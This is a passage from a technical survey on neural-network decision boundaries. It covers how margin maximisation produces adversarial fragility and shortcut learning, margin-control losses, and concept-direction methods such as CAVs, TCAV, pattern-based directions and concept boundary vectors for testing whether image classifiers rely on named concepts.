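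The blurred CIFAR-10 images come closer to the theorem's conditions, because their high frequencies are exactly zero. Yet the retrained networks became insensitive to high frequencies. Several differences could explain this:

- **Initialisation.** The leftover gradient in the theorem is proportional to the size of the initial weights. Melamed and colleagues also saw the effect in small networks with PyTorch's default initial weights and all layers trained, so it doesn't depend on an unusual starting point. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues did not vary the initial weights' size.
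- **Regularisation.** The theorem assumes none. The CIFAR-10 networks used weight decay, a form of L2 regularisation, with a strength of 0.0005. Over 50 epochs this would shrink an otherwise unchanged weight to about a third of its initial size, or to below 0.01 percent once one includes the effect of the momentum setting.
- **Architecture.** The theorem concerns a fully connected network, whereas a convolutional network applies the same small filters across the image. Small patches of a blurred image still vary slightly in every direction, so training can adjust all the filter weights.
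- **Scale of the search.** Each frequency measurement covered at most 24 of the 3,072 input dimensions, while the blurring emptied 2,304. If random leftover weights produced a boundary in the emptied space, a search in only 24 dimensions would typically find it about √(2,304/24), or ten, times as far away. The same effect appears in the 100-dimensional test, where the boundary was 12.36 away across all the useless directions but 102.0 away in three of them.

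Weight decay is probably an important factor, but these experiments cannot show how much each difference contributes. To separate their effects, one could train on the blurred images with and without weight decay, starting from several sizes of initial weights, and search all the emptied dimensions together.

Some short distances may remain under stronger weight decay. Stevinson and colleagues found that, across the strengths they tried, increasing weight decay reduced the number of dimensions a vision transformer effectively used from 29 to 6, while the correlation between attacks and interference rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Regularisation could therefore remove leftover weights while making useful features share more directions.

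A short margin along a direction shows that the network's predictions are sensitive to that direction. This sensitivity can come from a useful feature, but also from overfitting, leftover weights or interference.

### Removing a feature and measuring again

To find out whether a short distance comes from a learned feature, an investigator can generalise the CIFAR-10 experiment:

1. Measure the directional margin in the suspected direction or subspace on a set of test images.
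2. Remove the feature from every training image, leaving the rest of the image and its label unchanged.
3. Train a new network from scratch with the same architecture and settings.
4. Measure the margin again on the original test images.

If the boundary moves far away, the network had learned to use the feature from the data. If it stays close, the feature was not needed to put it there, and the architecture, initial weights or another feature may be responsible. Repeating the training with several sets of initial weights shows how much the distance varies by chance.

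Setting a feature to zero creates an empty direction in which leftover weights can keep the boundary close, so the new network could have a short margin for a different reason than the old one. Exchanging the feature between randomly chosen images is safer, because the feature still varies but no longer predicts the label. Ilyas and colleagues used this idea when they started each image in their robust training set from a random one. For CIFAR-10, the exchange would mean giving each image the high frequencies of another.

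The control also requires a way to remove one feature without damaging others. This is easy for a band of frequencies but harder for a ruler that covers part of a mole. The new network may also learn a substitute, so its accuracy shows whether the feature was necessary for the task, not whether the original network relied on it. After retraining, DenseNet-121 could classify images without high frequencies, but the original network, which used them, failed on most images when they were missing.

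## How margin maximisation leads to fragile boundaries and shortcuts

Many boundaries can separate the same training examples, so which one a network learns depends partly on how it was trained. Gradient descent on the logistic loss tends towards classifiers with large margins. In some settings, this tendency makes networks vulnerable to adversarial examples and reliant on shortcuts, even though one might expect a large margin to protect against both.

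### Why gradient descent favours a large margin

For an example x with label y, a linear classifier w·x has the score margin m = y(w·x), and the logistic loss is log(1 + e^(−m)). If a flat boundary can separate the classes, longer weight vectors always reduce the loss further, so the weights grow forever. The boundary depends only on their direction. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, prove that this direction converges to that of the shortest w for which

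y(w·x) ≥ 1 for every training example.

The closest example then lies 1/||w|| from the boundary, so the shortest w gives the largest margin.

An example with a large score margin m changes the weights by an amount roughly proportional to e^(−m). If two examples have score margins of 5 and 10, the first has about 150 times as much influence as the second. Once the weights have doubled in length, the score margins are 10 and 20, and the ratio is about 22,000. Eventually only the examples closest to the boundary still affect its direction, as in a support vector machine.

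The margin approaches its maximum very slowly. After t steps the loss is proportional to 1/t, but the margin's shortfall is proportional to 1/log t. Going from a thousand steps to a million makes the loss a thousand times smaller but only halves the shortfall, so the boundary can keep moving long after training accuracy reaches 100 percent.

The result depends on the loss and the training method. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and colleagues, 2018) shows that the result fails for losses that approach zero too slowly as the score margin grows. Soudry and colleagues add that Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight, has a different bias, although later work proved that Adam has a similar tendency towards large margins.

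The survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) uses the maximum-margin result to explain why trained classifiers do well on new examples, since standard theorems link large margins to low test error. Those theorems assume the new examples come from the same distribution as the training data, so they don't guarantee low error on data where a shortcut no longer works.

### What carries over to deep networks

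*Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) extends the result to networks in which multiplying all the parameters θ by c multiplies every score by c^L, for some fixed L. ReLU networks without constant terms have this property, with L equal to the number of layers. Lyu and Li define the normalised margin as the smallest score margin in the training set divided by ||θ||^L. Once the training loss is low enough, a smoothed version of this margin never decreases.

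They also show that the parameters approach directions that satisfy the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions for the largest normalised margin. Every maximum must satisfy these conditions, but other points can too. *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (Vardi, Shamir and Srebro, 2021) constructs two-layer ReLU networks for which gradient descent, in the limit of very small steps, reaches a point that is not even a local maximum. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (Cai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) extends the KKT result to many networks without the scaling property, including ones with residual connections, which let information skip layers. This extension applies only after the training loss has fallen below a threshold that depends on the network.

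Dividing the normalised margin by a bound on how fast the score can change gives a lower limit on the distance to the decision boundary in input space, but the true distance may be much larger. Lyu and Li found that longer training made their image networks more robust, so the margin and the distance can grow together, but they can also move in opposite directions.

### A larger normalised margin with a closer boundary

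Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, illustrate this with d training examples in d dimensions. Example x_j has the value √d in coordinate j and 0 everywhere else, and half the examples belong to each class. Two networks, each with one hidden unit per example, give all of them the correct score of +1 or −1:

- with thresholds: Σ y_j · max(0, 2x_j·x/d − 1)
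- without thresholds: Σ y_j · max(0, x_j·x/d)

If d = 10,000, each example has a length of 100. In the network with thresholds, another example's unit stays off until its coordinate rises by 50, and no change shorter than 50 can alter a prediction. In the network without thresholds, any rise in another coordinate immediately affects the score. Raising all 5,000 coordinates of the opposite class by 0.02 brings the score to zero, and the length of that change is only 1.41.

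| | With thresholds | Without thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Score margin of every example | 1 | 1 |
| Sum of squared parameters | 20,004 | 10,001 |
| Normalised margin | 0.00005 | 0.0001 |
| Distance to the boundary | at least 50 | 1.41 |
| Distance along one coordinate of the opposite class | 100 | 100 |

The network without thresholds has the larger normalised margin because its parameters are smaller, yet its boundary is far closer to the data. Each coordinate here is a useful feature, and its directional margin is the same in both networks (last row). Testing features one at a time would therefore miss the fragility, which appears only when many coordinates change together.

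Vardi and colleagues prove that every two-layer ReLU network satisfying the KKT conditions is fragile in this way if the training examples have length √d, are nearly perpendicular and include a fixed share of each class. The number of examples, m, can be at most (d + 1)/(3(p + 1)), where p is the largest absolute dot product between two examples. A single change of length at most a constant times √(d/m) then flips every training prediction when added to the examples in one class and subtracted from those in the other. This change is a multiple of Σ y_i x_i, so it depends on the data, not the network, which would explain why it transfers between networks. A robust network also exists for the same data, and flipping its predictions takes changes of length proportional to √d.

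For random points, the limit on the number of examples is only about √d, ignoring logarithmic factors. But in experiments with 100 to 1,000 dimensions, a single short change flipped the classification of all the examples at or near the smallest score margin, even when there were as many as d^1.5 examples. Those examples made up at least 92 percent of the training set. Networks with between 100 and 8,000 hidden units were about equally fragile.

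The theorem covers only training examples. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extends it to new examples from k clusters whose centres are nearly perpendicular. The training set can also be much larger, as long as it includes every cluster. Networks satisfying the KKT conditions classify new examples accurately, but the same change, of length about √(d/k), flips the predicted class of nearly all of them. The networks respond to the directions of all k clusters, whereas a robust network would respond only to the cluster nearest the input.

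These proofs describe the limit of infinitely long training. *Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) analyses gradient descent over a finite time on clusters with exactly perpendicular centres. The network starts from small weights, and only its first layer is trained. Each hidden unit learns a weighted average of cluster centres. When the training labels identify the individual clusters instead of just the two classes, the network learns the clusters separately, and the resulting classifier is as robust as the data allow, up to a constant factor.

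The harmful direction here combines features that all help with classification, so learned features can produce a short margin even if no single feature has a short directional margin. Melamed and colleagues describe a different kind of fragility, which they attribute to leftover initial weights.

### A shortcut that needs less weight

The same preference for small weights can favour a shortcut over a feature that determines the label perfectly. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, study a linear classifier on artificial data with 300 dimensions:

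x = (10z, y, δ).

The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The shortcut z equals y in 90 percent of cases and −y in the rest. The second coordinate is a stable feature that always equals y. The vector δ contains 298 independent noise values, each with variance 1.

A weight of 1 on the stable feature contributes +1 or −1 to the score. Since the shortcut coordinate is +10 or −10, a weight of 0.1 contributes just as much. The squared weights are 1 and 0.01, so the shortcut adds one hundredth as much to the squared length of the weight vector. A method that favours short weight vectors therefore favours the shortcut.

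The shortcut alone gets a tenth of the examples wrong. Puli and colleagues call these the leftover group and the other nine-tenths the shortcut group. The classifier can correct its errors on the leftover training examples by using their noise. Suppose there is just one leftover training example, with label y and noise δ. A shortcut weight of 0.1 gives it a score margin of −1, so the noise has to add 2 to bring the margin to 1. Noise weights of (2/298)yδ do this, because the squared length of δ is about 298. These weights have a squared length of only 4/298, or about 0.013.

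The same noise weights also shift the score of each of the other examples by a random amount, typically about 0.12 in either direction. Among a thousand examples, the lowest score margin may be near 0.6. Multiplying all the weights by 1.6 raises every score margin to about 1 or more and gives the weight vector a squared length of about 0.06. The closest training example is then about 4 from the boundary, compared with 1 if the classifier used only the stable feature. Maximising the margin therefore favours the shortcut and memorised noise.

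The theorem of Puli and colleagues covers larger leftover groups. Let n be the number of training examples, k the size of the leftover group, d the number of dimensions and B the scale of the shortcut, which is 10 in their data. There are constants C₁ and C₂ such that, if n is large enough and

k < n/10, d ≥ C₁ k log(3n) and B > C₂√(d/k),

then with probability at least 1 − 1/(3n) the maximum-margin classifier satisfies B·w_z > w_y, where w_z and w_y are its weights on the shortcut and the stable feature. On new leftover examples its accuracy is at most 50 percent, because the shortcut outweighs the stable feature and the memorised noise no longer helps.

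In their simulation, Puli and colleagues trained a model on 1,000 examples and tested it on data in which the shortcut agreed with the label only 10 percent of the time. Training accuracy was 100 percent, but test accuracy stayed below 40 percent even after 50,000 passes through the training data. Test accuracy was about 90 percent on the shortcut group and 30 percent on the leftover group.

Margin maximisation may not fully explain this simulation. With about 100 leftover examples, the theorem applies in 300 dimensions only if C₁ is below about 0.4. Fitting all the leftover examples using noise would also require a squared weight of about 1.3 (0.013 per example), while the stable feature needs only 1. The true maximum-margin classifier may therefore rely mainly on the stable feature here.

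Slow convergence is another possible cause. After the first step from zero weights, the shortcut's weight is about eight times the stable feature's. The shortcut's values are also ten times as large, so it contributes about 80 times as much to the score. Training may not have undone this early imbalance. The final training loss of around 10⁻⁹ that Puli and colleagues report doesn't rule this out, because the loss can become tiny long before the boundary stops moving.

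### Reading the weights from distances

The data model also shows why raw directional margins can mislead. A classifier with weights of 0.1 on the shortcut and 1 on the stable feature relies on both equally, because the shortcut's two values are 20 apart and the stable feature's are 2 apart. If z and y are both 1, the score is 2, so the boundary is 20 away along the shortcut and 2 away along the stable feature. Reversing either feature brings the example exactly to the boundary, but the raw distances might lead someone to conclude that the shortcut hardly matters. To compare features, an investigator should divide each directional margin by how much the feature varies.

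A shortcut causes errors only if it can outweigh the stable feature, so a finite directional margin along the shortcut doesn't prove that it causes errors. Nagarajan and colleagues had earlier explained why maximum-margin classifiers give a shortcut some weight even if a perfect stable feature is available. Puli and colleagues give an example in which the shortcut has positive weight but test accuracy is 100 percent.

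Nagarajan and colleagues studied overparameterised models, which have more parameters than training examples. Other researchers also named overparameterisation as a cause of shortcut learning, since it makes exceptions easy to memorise. But Puli and colleagues proved that shortcut learning doesn't require overparameterisation. Even when d is smaller than n, the maximum-margin classifier can rely more on the shortcut if the leftover group is small enough.

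### Making the score margins equal

The stable feature can give every example the same score margin, but using the shortcut gives the two groups different score margins. Puli and colleagues prove that if there are fewer dimensions than training examples (d < n) and a linear classifier gives every training example the same positive score margin b, its weights are b on the stable feature and zero on everything else. This is because the equations y(w·x) = b then have only one solution, provided there is at least one leftover example.

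They therefore tested four "margin control" losses, which discourage large score margins instead of always rewarding them:

- **Spectral decoupling**, which Pezeshki and colleagues had introduced for a different reason, adds λf(x)² to the logistic loss, where f(x) is the score.
- **Log penalty** adds λ log(1 + f(x)²), which grows more slowly for large scores.
- **Stitching** uses the logistic loss up to a chosen score margin u, then makes the loss rise again.
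- **Damping** multiplies the score margin m by 1 − σ(m/T) before computing the loss, where σ is the logistic function and T is a constant. The loss is lowest at m ≈ 1.28T. Puli and colleagues give 0.278T, which is actually the largest value of the damped score margin.

The researchers tested the losses on Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments. In CelebA, gender is a shortcut for recognising blond hair, and in CivilComments, mentions of demographic groups are a shortcut for recognising toxic comments. They compared the losses with ordinary training and with Just Train Twice and Correct-n-Contrast, which first train one model to find likely leftover examples and then train another to correct for the shortcut. The table gives the percentage accuracy on the worst group. Each group combines a label with a shortcut value. In the last three columns, the researchers chose settings without knowing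 the groups.

| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | CivilComments | CelebA, groups unknown | Waterbirds, groups unknown | CivilComments, groups unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.8 | 70.8 | 60.1 | 57.5 | 69.1 | 60.7 |
| Just Train Twice | 75.2 | 71.7 | 69.9 | 53.3 | 71.7 | 53.4 |
| Correct-n-Contrast | 81.1 | 68.0 | 68.8 | 67.8 | 60.0 | 61.4 |
| Log penalty | 82.8 | 78.2 | 68.4 | 74.2 | 77.9 | 66.8 |
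| Damping | 79.4 | 78.6 | 69.6 | 70.8 | 74.8 | 65.6 |
| Spectral decoupling | 81.4 | 80.5 | 69.9 | 70.3 | 78.7 | 67.8 |
| Stitching | 81.1 | 75.9 | 67.8 | 76.7 | 74.5 | 66.0 |

All four losses beat ordinary training on every dataset, and their advantage over the two-stage methods is clearest when the groups are unknown. But each figure averages only two runs, and the results of ordinary training on CelebA had a standard deviation of 9.4 points in the first setting. Ordinary training on CelebA also improved by more than 20 points with different learning rates and weight decay. In its best run, the two groups had similar losses, which Puli and colleagues take as a sign that these settings had also controlled the score margins.

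A gap in score margins between groups can therefore reveal a shortcut. Investigators should measure the gap on new examples, because memorised noise can raise the score margins of leftover training examples.

### Shortcuts that survive margin control

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) show in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* that a shortcut can still dominate when score margins are controlled. They study linear networks on data from several clusters. Most examples are in clusters that fit the shortcut, and a minority are in clusters that conflict with it.

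Suppose that the cluster centres are perpendicular. Cluster k contains a fraction π_k of the data and has a centre of length r_k, and V is the variance within clusters, averaged over all the data. If training minimises squared error, the classifier's weight along the direction of that centre has the size

π_k r_k / (V + π_k r_k²).

If V is zero, this is 1/r_k, so the size of the cluster has no effect. Suppose a large cluster has 45 percent of the data and a small one has 5 percent, both with centres of length 1. With V = 0.1, their weights are 0.82 and 0.33. With V = 1, they are 0.31 and 0.05, so the large cluster's direction has 6.5 times the weight of the small one's. When examples vary within clusters, no linear classifier can give every example the same score, and the best compromise favours the clusters with more examples.

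This matters for margin control because strong spectral decoupling leads to the same boundary as squared error. A large penalty keeps all scores close to zero, where the logistic loss is approximately log 2 − yf/2. In the version that Lim and colleagues use, the penalty is λf²/2, and the sum differs only by a constant from

(λ/2) · (f − y/(2λ))².

The classifier then fits labels of ±1/(2λ) by squared error. Shrinking the labels shrinks the scores but does not move the boundary. If training already uses squared error, adding the penalty with λ = 1 halves every score margin without changing any example's distance from the boundary. Lim and colleagues saw the same pattern in a two-layer ReLU network trained on four clusters in two dimensions.

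This doesn't contradict the uniform-margin theorem, which assumes a stable feature without noise. If we add noise of variance 1 to the stable feature in Puli and colleagues' data and fit the two features by squared error, the shortcut contributes ±0.59 to the score and the label-dependent part of the stable feature contributes ±0.26. Without the added noise, the shortcut would contribute 0 and the stable feature ±1. However, the noisy stable feature no longer determines the label, so the shortcut improves predictions on data like the training set, and relying on it is no longer just a side effect of how the classifier was trained.

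Equal or small score margins are therefore weak evidence that a classifier ignores a shortcut. Spectral decoupling raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 70.8 to 80.5 percent, but the classifier still misclassified almost a fifth of the worst group. To see what has changed, investigators need to measure the boundary's position and orientation as well as the scores.

### Shortcuts that training learns first

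Lim and colleagues also explain why networks learn shortcuts early, using the neural tangent kernel. This kernel measures how much a training step on one example changes the output for another. Its eigenfunctions are output patterns that a very wide network learns independently, each at a rate proportional to its eigenvalue. For the clusters above, the eigenvalue is V + π_k r_k². With V = 0.1, it is 0.55 for the large cluster and 0.15 for the small one, so the network learns the large cluster's direction almost four times as fast.

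They tested this on Waterbirds and CelebA with ResNet-18. Labels that matched the shortcut aligned more closely with the kernel's top eigenfunctions than the true labels did. They found these shortcut labels by inspecting the network's test predictions, so the labels' close match with those predictions isn't independent evidence. Fast learning doesn't guarantee a large final weight. Moving a cluster's centre farther out raises its eigenvalue but can lower its weight, since a smaller weight can then produce the same score.

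Earlier work on simplicity bias found that networks tend to learn linear features before non-linear ones. This tendency cannot explain the preference in Puli and colleagues' data, where both features are linear. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analyse a case where it does apply. In their setup, the label depends on whether two inputs differ, which no linear classifier can detect, and a third input is a linear shortcut that usually equals the label.

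A two-layer ReLU network learns the shortcut first, at an exponential rate. Most examples soon have large score margins, which makes their gradients small and slows training before the network has learned the true rule. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that accuracy approaches 100 percent on examples that fit the shortcut and 0 percent on the others, even when there is enough data to learn the true rule if the shortcut were absent. Their proof requires the share of examples that conflict with the shortcut to shrink towards zero as the number of dimensions grows.

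Their preliminary experiments suggest that when that share stays constant, the network eventually learns the true rule but keeps the shortcut in a separate group of hidden units. The directional margin along the shortcut could then stay small even if the network classifies both groups correctly.

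## Concept directions compared with the boundary's normal

An investigator can test whether a classifier relies on a named concept, such as a ruler, by comparing the normal of its decision boundary with a concept direction, a vector meant to represent the ruler in one of the network's layers. If a step along the concept direction brings the representation closer to the boundary, the classifier may rely on rulers. The result depends on how the investigator finds the concept direction, and the most common method can find one that differs from the change a ruler actually causes in the representation.

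### Concept activation vectors

Been Kim and colleagues introduced concept activation vectors (CAVs) in 2018. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, describe the procedure:

1. Collect images that show the concept and a second set, often chosen at random, to serve as negative examples.
2. Run the network on both sets and record the activations of one layer.
3. Train a linear probe to tell the two sets of activations apart.
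4. Take the normal vector v of the probe's boundary as the concept direction.

The concept activation vector (CAV) is normal to the probe's boundary, which separates images with rulers from images without them, while the classifier's boundary separates melanoma from benign moles. Both boundaries lie in the same space, but training the probe doesn't use the classifier's later layers. A CAV by itself can therefore show only that the layer encodes the concept.

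Testing with CAVs (TCAV) brings in the later layers. Let a be the activations for an input and f_k(a) the score that the rest of the network computes for class k. The sensitivity is

S = ∇f_k(a) · v,

the rate at which the score rises as the activations move along v. The TCAV score is the fraction of inputs from class k for which S is positive. Investigators also train CAVs on random sets of images and treat a concept's score as significant only if it differs from the random ones.

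A positive S means that a very small step along v raises the score of class k, but a rival class's score may rise even faster. If v is (1, 0) and the gradients for class k and its rival are (1, 0) and (3, 0), then S is 1, but each unit step reduces the lead of class k by 2. Using the gradient of the score difference f_k − f_l, where l is the rival class, avoids this problem.

The size of S depends on the length of v, which is arbitrary for a probe. The TCAV score depends only on the signs of the sensitivities, so it is 1 whether every sensitivity is 0.001 or 10. A concept that strongly raises the class score for half the images and lowers it for the rest gets a TCAV score of 0.5, which researchers usually interpret as little influence. If the rest of the network is linear, the gradient is the same for every image and the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1. Neither S nor the TCAV score gives the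 distance to the decision boundary.

### Suppressors, filters and patterns

A probe can give a large weight to an activation that has nothing to do with the concept. Suppose a layer has two activations,

x₁ = y + n and x₂ = n,

where y is 1 if the concept is present and −1 if it is absent, and n is Gaussian noise with a variance of 4. A probe that uses only x₁ is right 69 percent of the time, and one that uses only x₂ does no better than chance. But x₁ − x₂ = y, so a probe with weights (1, −1) is always right. The activation x₂ is a suppressor, which helps the probe by cancelling the noise in x₁.

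The weight vector (1, −1) is a filter, a direction used to read out the signal. When the concept appears, x₁ rises by 2 and x₂ stays the same, so the activations move along (1, 0). This direction, along which the signal varies, is a pattern. Here the filter and the pattern are 45 degrees apart.

Haufe and colleagues derived a conversion between them in 2014 for the analysis of brain recordings. Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, give it in this form, where z = w·x is the output of a filter w:

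pattern = cov(x, z) / var(z).

The numerator equals Σw, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. In the example, Σ has the rows (5, 4) and (4, 4), so Σw = (5 − 4, 4 − 4) = (1, 0). The variance of z is 1, so the pattern is also (1, 0), as expected.

The choice of direction can reverse the conclusion about a classifier. The table compares three classifiers that read these activations.

| Class score | Gradient | Gradient · filter | Gradient · pattern | Change in score when the concept appears |
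|---|---|---|---|---|
| −x₂ | (0, −1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ + x₂ | (1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| x₁ − x₂ | (1, −1) | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The filter suggests that the first classifier relies on the concept, although its score is pure noise, and that the second doesn't respond to the concept, although it does. The pattern gives the right answer for all three classifiers.

Regularisation moves a probe from the filter towards the pattern. Ridge regression penalises the squared length of the weights. With a penalty of strength λ, its solution here is proportional to (1, −4/(4 + λ)), which is (1, −1) without a penalty, (1, −0.5) for λ = 4 and about (1, −0.04) for λ = 100. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) show more generally in *Concept Activation Vectors* that strongly regularised ridge regression on two sets of equal size approaches the difference between their mean activations. Two investigators with the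 same images could therefore get different TCAV results by choosing different penalties.

### Pattern-based directions in image networks

*Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2025) proposes using the pattern as the concept direction. If each image either has the concept or doesn't, the pattern is the mean activation of the images with the concept minus the mean activation of those without it.

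Filters and patterns provably change in opposite ways when an activation is rescaled. Multiplying one activation by γ divides its weight in an unregularised logistic probe by γ, but multiplies its component of the pattern by γ. This matters because a ReLU network's activations can be rescaled without changing any of its predictions.

Suppose the gradient of the class score is (1, −2) and the filter and the pattern are both (1, 1), so each has a dot product of −1 with the gradient. If we halve the first activation and double the weights applied to it in the next layer, the gradient becomes (2, −2) and the filter becomes (2, 1), so their dot product is 2. The pattern becomes (0.5, 1), and its dot product with the gradient is still −1. The filter-based sensitivity has changed sign even though the network makes the same predictions.

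To test the directions, Pahde and colleagues made three datasets with known concepts. They put timestamps on 1 percent of the melanoma images in ISIC2019, a collection of skin photographs, and brightened 20 percent of the hand X-rays in one age group of a bone-age dataset. They also generated cartoon birds in ten classes, each defined by one part, such as a yellow beak of a certain shape, with all other parts chosen at random.

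For each image, they measured the true concept direction as the difference between the activations with and without the concept. In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, an older image network, patterns were closer to this direction than filters from SVMs, but the filters separated the two sets of images better. The comparison favours patterns to some extent, because the average of these paired differences is a difference of means. But it measures how the activations move when someone adds the concept, which is what matters for reliance.

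On the bird images, a network has to use the defining part, so the TCAV score for that part should be far from 0.5. With patterns, the scores for VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0 were as far from 0.5 as possible. With filters, the scores were closer to 0.5, although most filters classified more than 90 percent of unseen images correctly. One weakness of measuring distance from 0.5 is that a score of 0, which would mean that the defining part lowers the class score, counts as much as a score of 1.

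All the methods got perfect results on ResNet-18. Pahde and colleagues attribute this to the concepts being poorly localised in that network. Another possible reason is that only averaging and a linear step follow its last block. If they took the activations from that block, the TCAV score had to be 0 or 1 for any concept direction.

They also used the directions to correct networks that had learned a shortcut. They trained these networks further with the added penalty (∇f(a) · v)², which penalizes changes in f(a) as a moves along v. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, on skin photographs after they added a timestamp to every test image.

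| Network | No correction | SVM filter | Logistic filter | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 28 | 36 | 37 | 69 |
| ResNet-50 | 51 | 68 | 69 | 71 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 55 | 65 | 67 | 72 |
| Vision transformer | 67 | 61 | 72 | 73 |

Correction with patterns lowered accuracy on images without timestamps by at most 2 points. Its advantage over the best filter was large only for VGG16. For real band-aids in the same collection, all methods performed almost equally well, partly because the band-aids had little effect on two of the networks even before correction.

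The VGG16 results also show that a TCAV score is a poor measure of a shortcut's strength. Pahde and colleagues used the true timestamp direction to calculate each corrected network's score. The score was 0.07 from neutral for the network corrected with the logistic filter and 0.10 from neutral for the one corrected with the pattern. Yet timestamps did far more damage to the network corrected with the logistic filter, which was only 37 percent accurate. The TCAV score records only the sign of each sensitivity, and a penalty can make a sensitivity much smaller without changing its sign.

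### Vectors from pairs near a boundary

Walker (2024), in *Concept Boundary Vectors*, builds a concept direction from the examples closest to the border between two concepts. The algorithm has four steps:

1. For each activation vector of the target concept, find the nearest one of the source concept, and vice versa. Each match gives a pair.
2. Keep a pair from the target side only if its target vector is also the nearest match for some source vector. Apply the same rule in reverse to pairs from the source side.
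3. For each remaining pair, subtract the source vector from the target vector and scale the difference to length 1.
4. Search for the vector with the highest average cosine similarity to these differences.

The printed pseudocode loops over the target-side pairs twice and never uses the source-side pairs. This appears to be a mistake, because the text describes both. The search in step 4 has an exact solution, since the unit vector with the highest average similarity is the mean of the differences, scaled to length 1.

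This border lies between two groups of data points, and as with a CAV, finding it uses nothing from the classifier's later layers. In the suppressor example, the activations with the concept lie on the line x₁ − x₂ = 1, and those without it lie on the parallel line x₁ − x₂ = −1. With enough examples, each point's nearest match in the other group is straight across the gap, so the differences point along (1, −1). The concept boundary vector is therefore the filter, and it has the same problem with suppressors as an ordinary CAV.

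Walker tested the method on a small convolutional network trained on MNIST, treating each digit as a concept and using a layer with 64 activations. For almost every pair of digits, moving along the concept boundary vector raised the target digit's score faster and lowered the source digit's score more strongly than moving along the CAV. But this measure grows with the vector's length, which the vector's definition does not fix, so the comparison is fair only if both vectors have the same length. The concepts were also the classes the network had learned to separate, so the border between two concepts was probably close to the decision boundary. The result might differ for a concept that is not a class, such as a ruler in the images given to a melanoma classifier.

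Another test checked whether the vector from digit 1 to digit 2 plus the vector from 2 to 3 points towards the vector from 1 to 3. Concept boundary vectors passed more often than CAVs. Differences of means always pass exactly, because the mean for digit 2 cancels, so passing doesn't show that the classifier uses the direction.

In a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10, the algorithm found fewer pairs in later layers, which increases the risk that a few unusual images determine the vector. Its running time also grows with the square of the number of examples.

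### Learning filters and patterns together

CAVs and concept boundary vectors require someone to name the concept first. Doumanoglou and colleagues instead learn many directions from unlabelled images and name them afterwards. For each concept, they learn a decoding direction, which is a filter that detects it, and an encoding direction, which is a pattern. Their model writes the activations x at one position in an image as

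x = Sα + Dβ + c,

where the columns of S are the encoding directions, α holds the amount of each concept, Dβ is unrelated variation and c is a constant.

The method trains a set of linear detectors so that only a few respond at any position. It then estimates each encoding direction with the formula of Haufe and colleagues, using only the positions where the detector responds. This is necessary because some concepts exclude each other. If a position that shows a car never shows a tree, including every position would make the direction for "car" partly mean "no tree". Another training term makes each filter perpendicular to the encoding directions of all the other concepts.

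The method also uses the classifier's later layers. For each position, it computes the smallest change to the activation that puts every detector at its threshold. With a single detector, this equals DeepFool's step to a flat boundary. Training then adjusts the directions so that the classifier's predicted probabilities at the changed activations are as even as possible. This brings the detectors' boundaries together near a point where all the classes tie, on the assumption that a classifier should be undecided when the evidence for every concept is ambiguous. That assumption may fail if a network has a default class that it predicts when evidence is lacking. In the method's constrained version, the change to the activation can only follow the encoding directions.

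On eight-dimensional artificial data with three concepts and two sources of unrelated variation, the method found all three concepts and their encoding directions. Its typical error in estimating the amount of each concept was 0.06, compared with 0.31 without the term that makes the filters perpendicular to other concepts.

In real networks the true directions are unknown, so Doumanoglou and colleagues took images in which a detector responded, changed the pixels to strengthen the response, and recorded how the activations moved. In ResNet-18 and EfficientNet, about 90 percent of the encoding directions had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with this movement. The agreement was visibly worse when they estimated the directions from all positions.

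They then took a ResNet-18 scene classifier and compared 512 learned directions with its 512 individual activations and with the principal components, the perpendicular directions of greatest variance. They named each direction using images in which people had marked the concepts. Precision is the share of a detector's responses that are correct, and recall is the share of the concept's appearances that the detector finds. They measured influence by moving the activations along each direction and scoring, from 0 to 1, how consistently each class's probability rose or fell.

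| Directions | Precision | Recall | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal components | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.74 |
| Individual activations | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| Learned, unconstrained | 0.82 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| Learned, constrained | 0.81 | 0.20 | 0.63 |

The directions that were easiest to name had the least influence. A principal component may mix several concepts and so affect many classes, while a direction for "batter's box" may affect only a few. In VGG16, however, the learned directions had slightly more influence than the others. Like TCAV, this measure ignores the size of the effect.

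Constrained training increased the number of directions with a statistically significant influence on at least one class. The number rose from 93 to 673 out of 1,120 in EfficientNet and from 370 to 1,353 out of 1,792 in a ResNet-50 trained to recognise actions, but only from 291 to 304 out of 448 in ResNet-18. The constrained version also includes the term that makes filters perpendicular to other concepts, so it's unclear from these numbers how much of the gain comes from using the classifier's predictions.

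With both directions, one can split a class score into contributions from individual concepts. Each contribution is the dot product of the class's weight vector and the concept's encoding direction, multiplied by the amount of the concept that the filter measures in the image. Doumanoglou and colleagues did this for a photograph of a baseball field whose class score was 19.7, and accounted for all but 0.28 of it. The largest positive contributions came from the batter's box, the stadium and the absence of trains and forest roads. However, the calculation includes a correction for imperfect training, which reversed the sign of several contributions, including the one for trains, so the individual contributions are less reliable than their total.

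### Why concept directions are unstable

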